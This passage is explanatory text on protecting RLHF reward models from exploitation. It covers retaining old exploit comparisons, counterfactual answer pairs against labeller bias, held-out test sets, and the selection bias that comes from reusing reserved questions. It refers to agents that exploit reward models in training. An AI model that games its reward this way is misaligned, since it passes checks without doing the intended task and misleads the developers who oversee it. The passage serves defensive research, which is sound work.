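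Wolf and colleagues' results favour keeping every old comparison when new ones are added, and restarting the agent from its original state. Keeping old exploits in the data also helps prevent their return, because a reward model retrained without them may stop rejecting them. Some of the answers being compared should come from other models or from people, because if the agent's answers all share a flaw, comparing them with each other can't teach the reward model to penalise it.

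The best protection against the kind of bias that Hahm and colleagues created is to have people compare pairs of answers that differ only in the suspicious feature. A developer can make these pairs by taking good answers that contain the feature and editing it out. Labellers then have no difference in quality to reward. The edited answers can also go into the agent's training data, so that it has good examples without the feature. Asking labellers to explain their choices is a weaker remedy, because Wu's participants readily justified choices they hadn't made.

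Some data has to be held out of the retraining cycle, and ordinary comparisons aren't enough. Baldo and colleagues' original and repaired reward models were right on 78.5 and 78.6 percent of their test comparisons, but those scores didn't reveal that both models would be exploited in training. A better held-out set would contain questions with known answers, some exploits the reward model has never seen in training, and answers from the latest agent that people have checked carefully without a short time limit.

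The reserved questions become a less reliable test if the developer keeps using them to make decisions. Suppose that 20 versions of an agent are each right half the time, and the developer picks the one with the best score on 100 reserved questions. If their results are independent, the winner will score about 59 percent on average through luck alone. The developer therefore needs a second reserved set, and should not use it until after choosing the final version.
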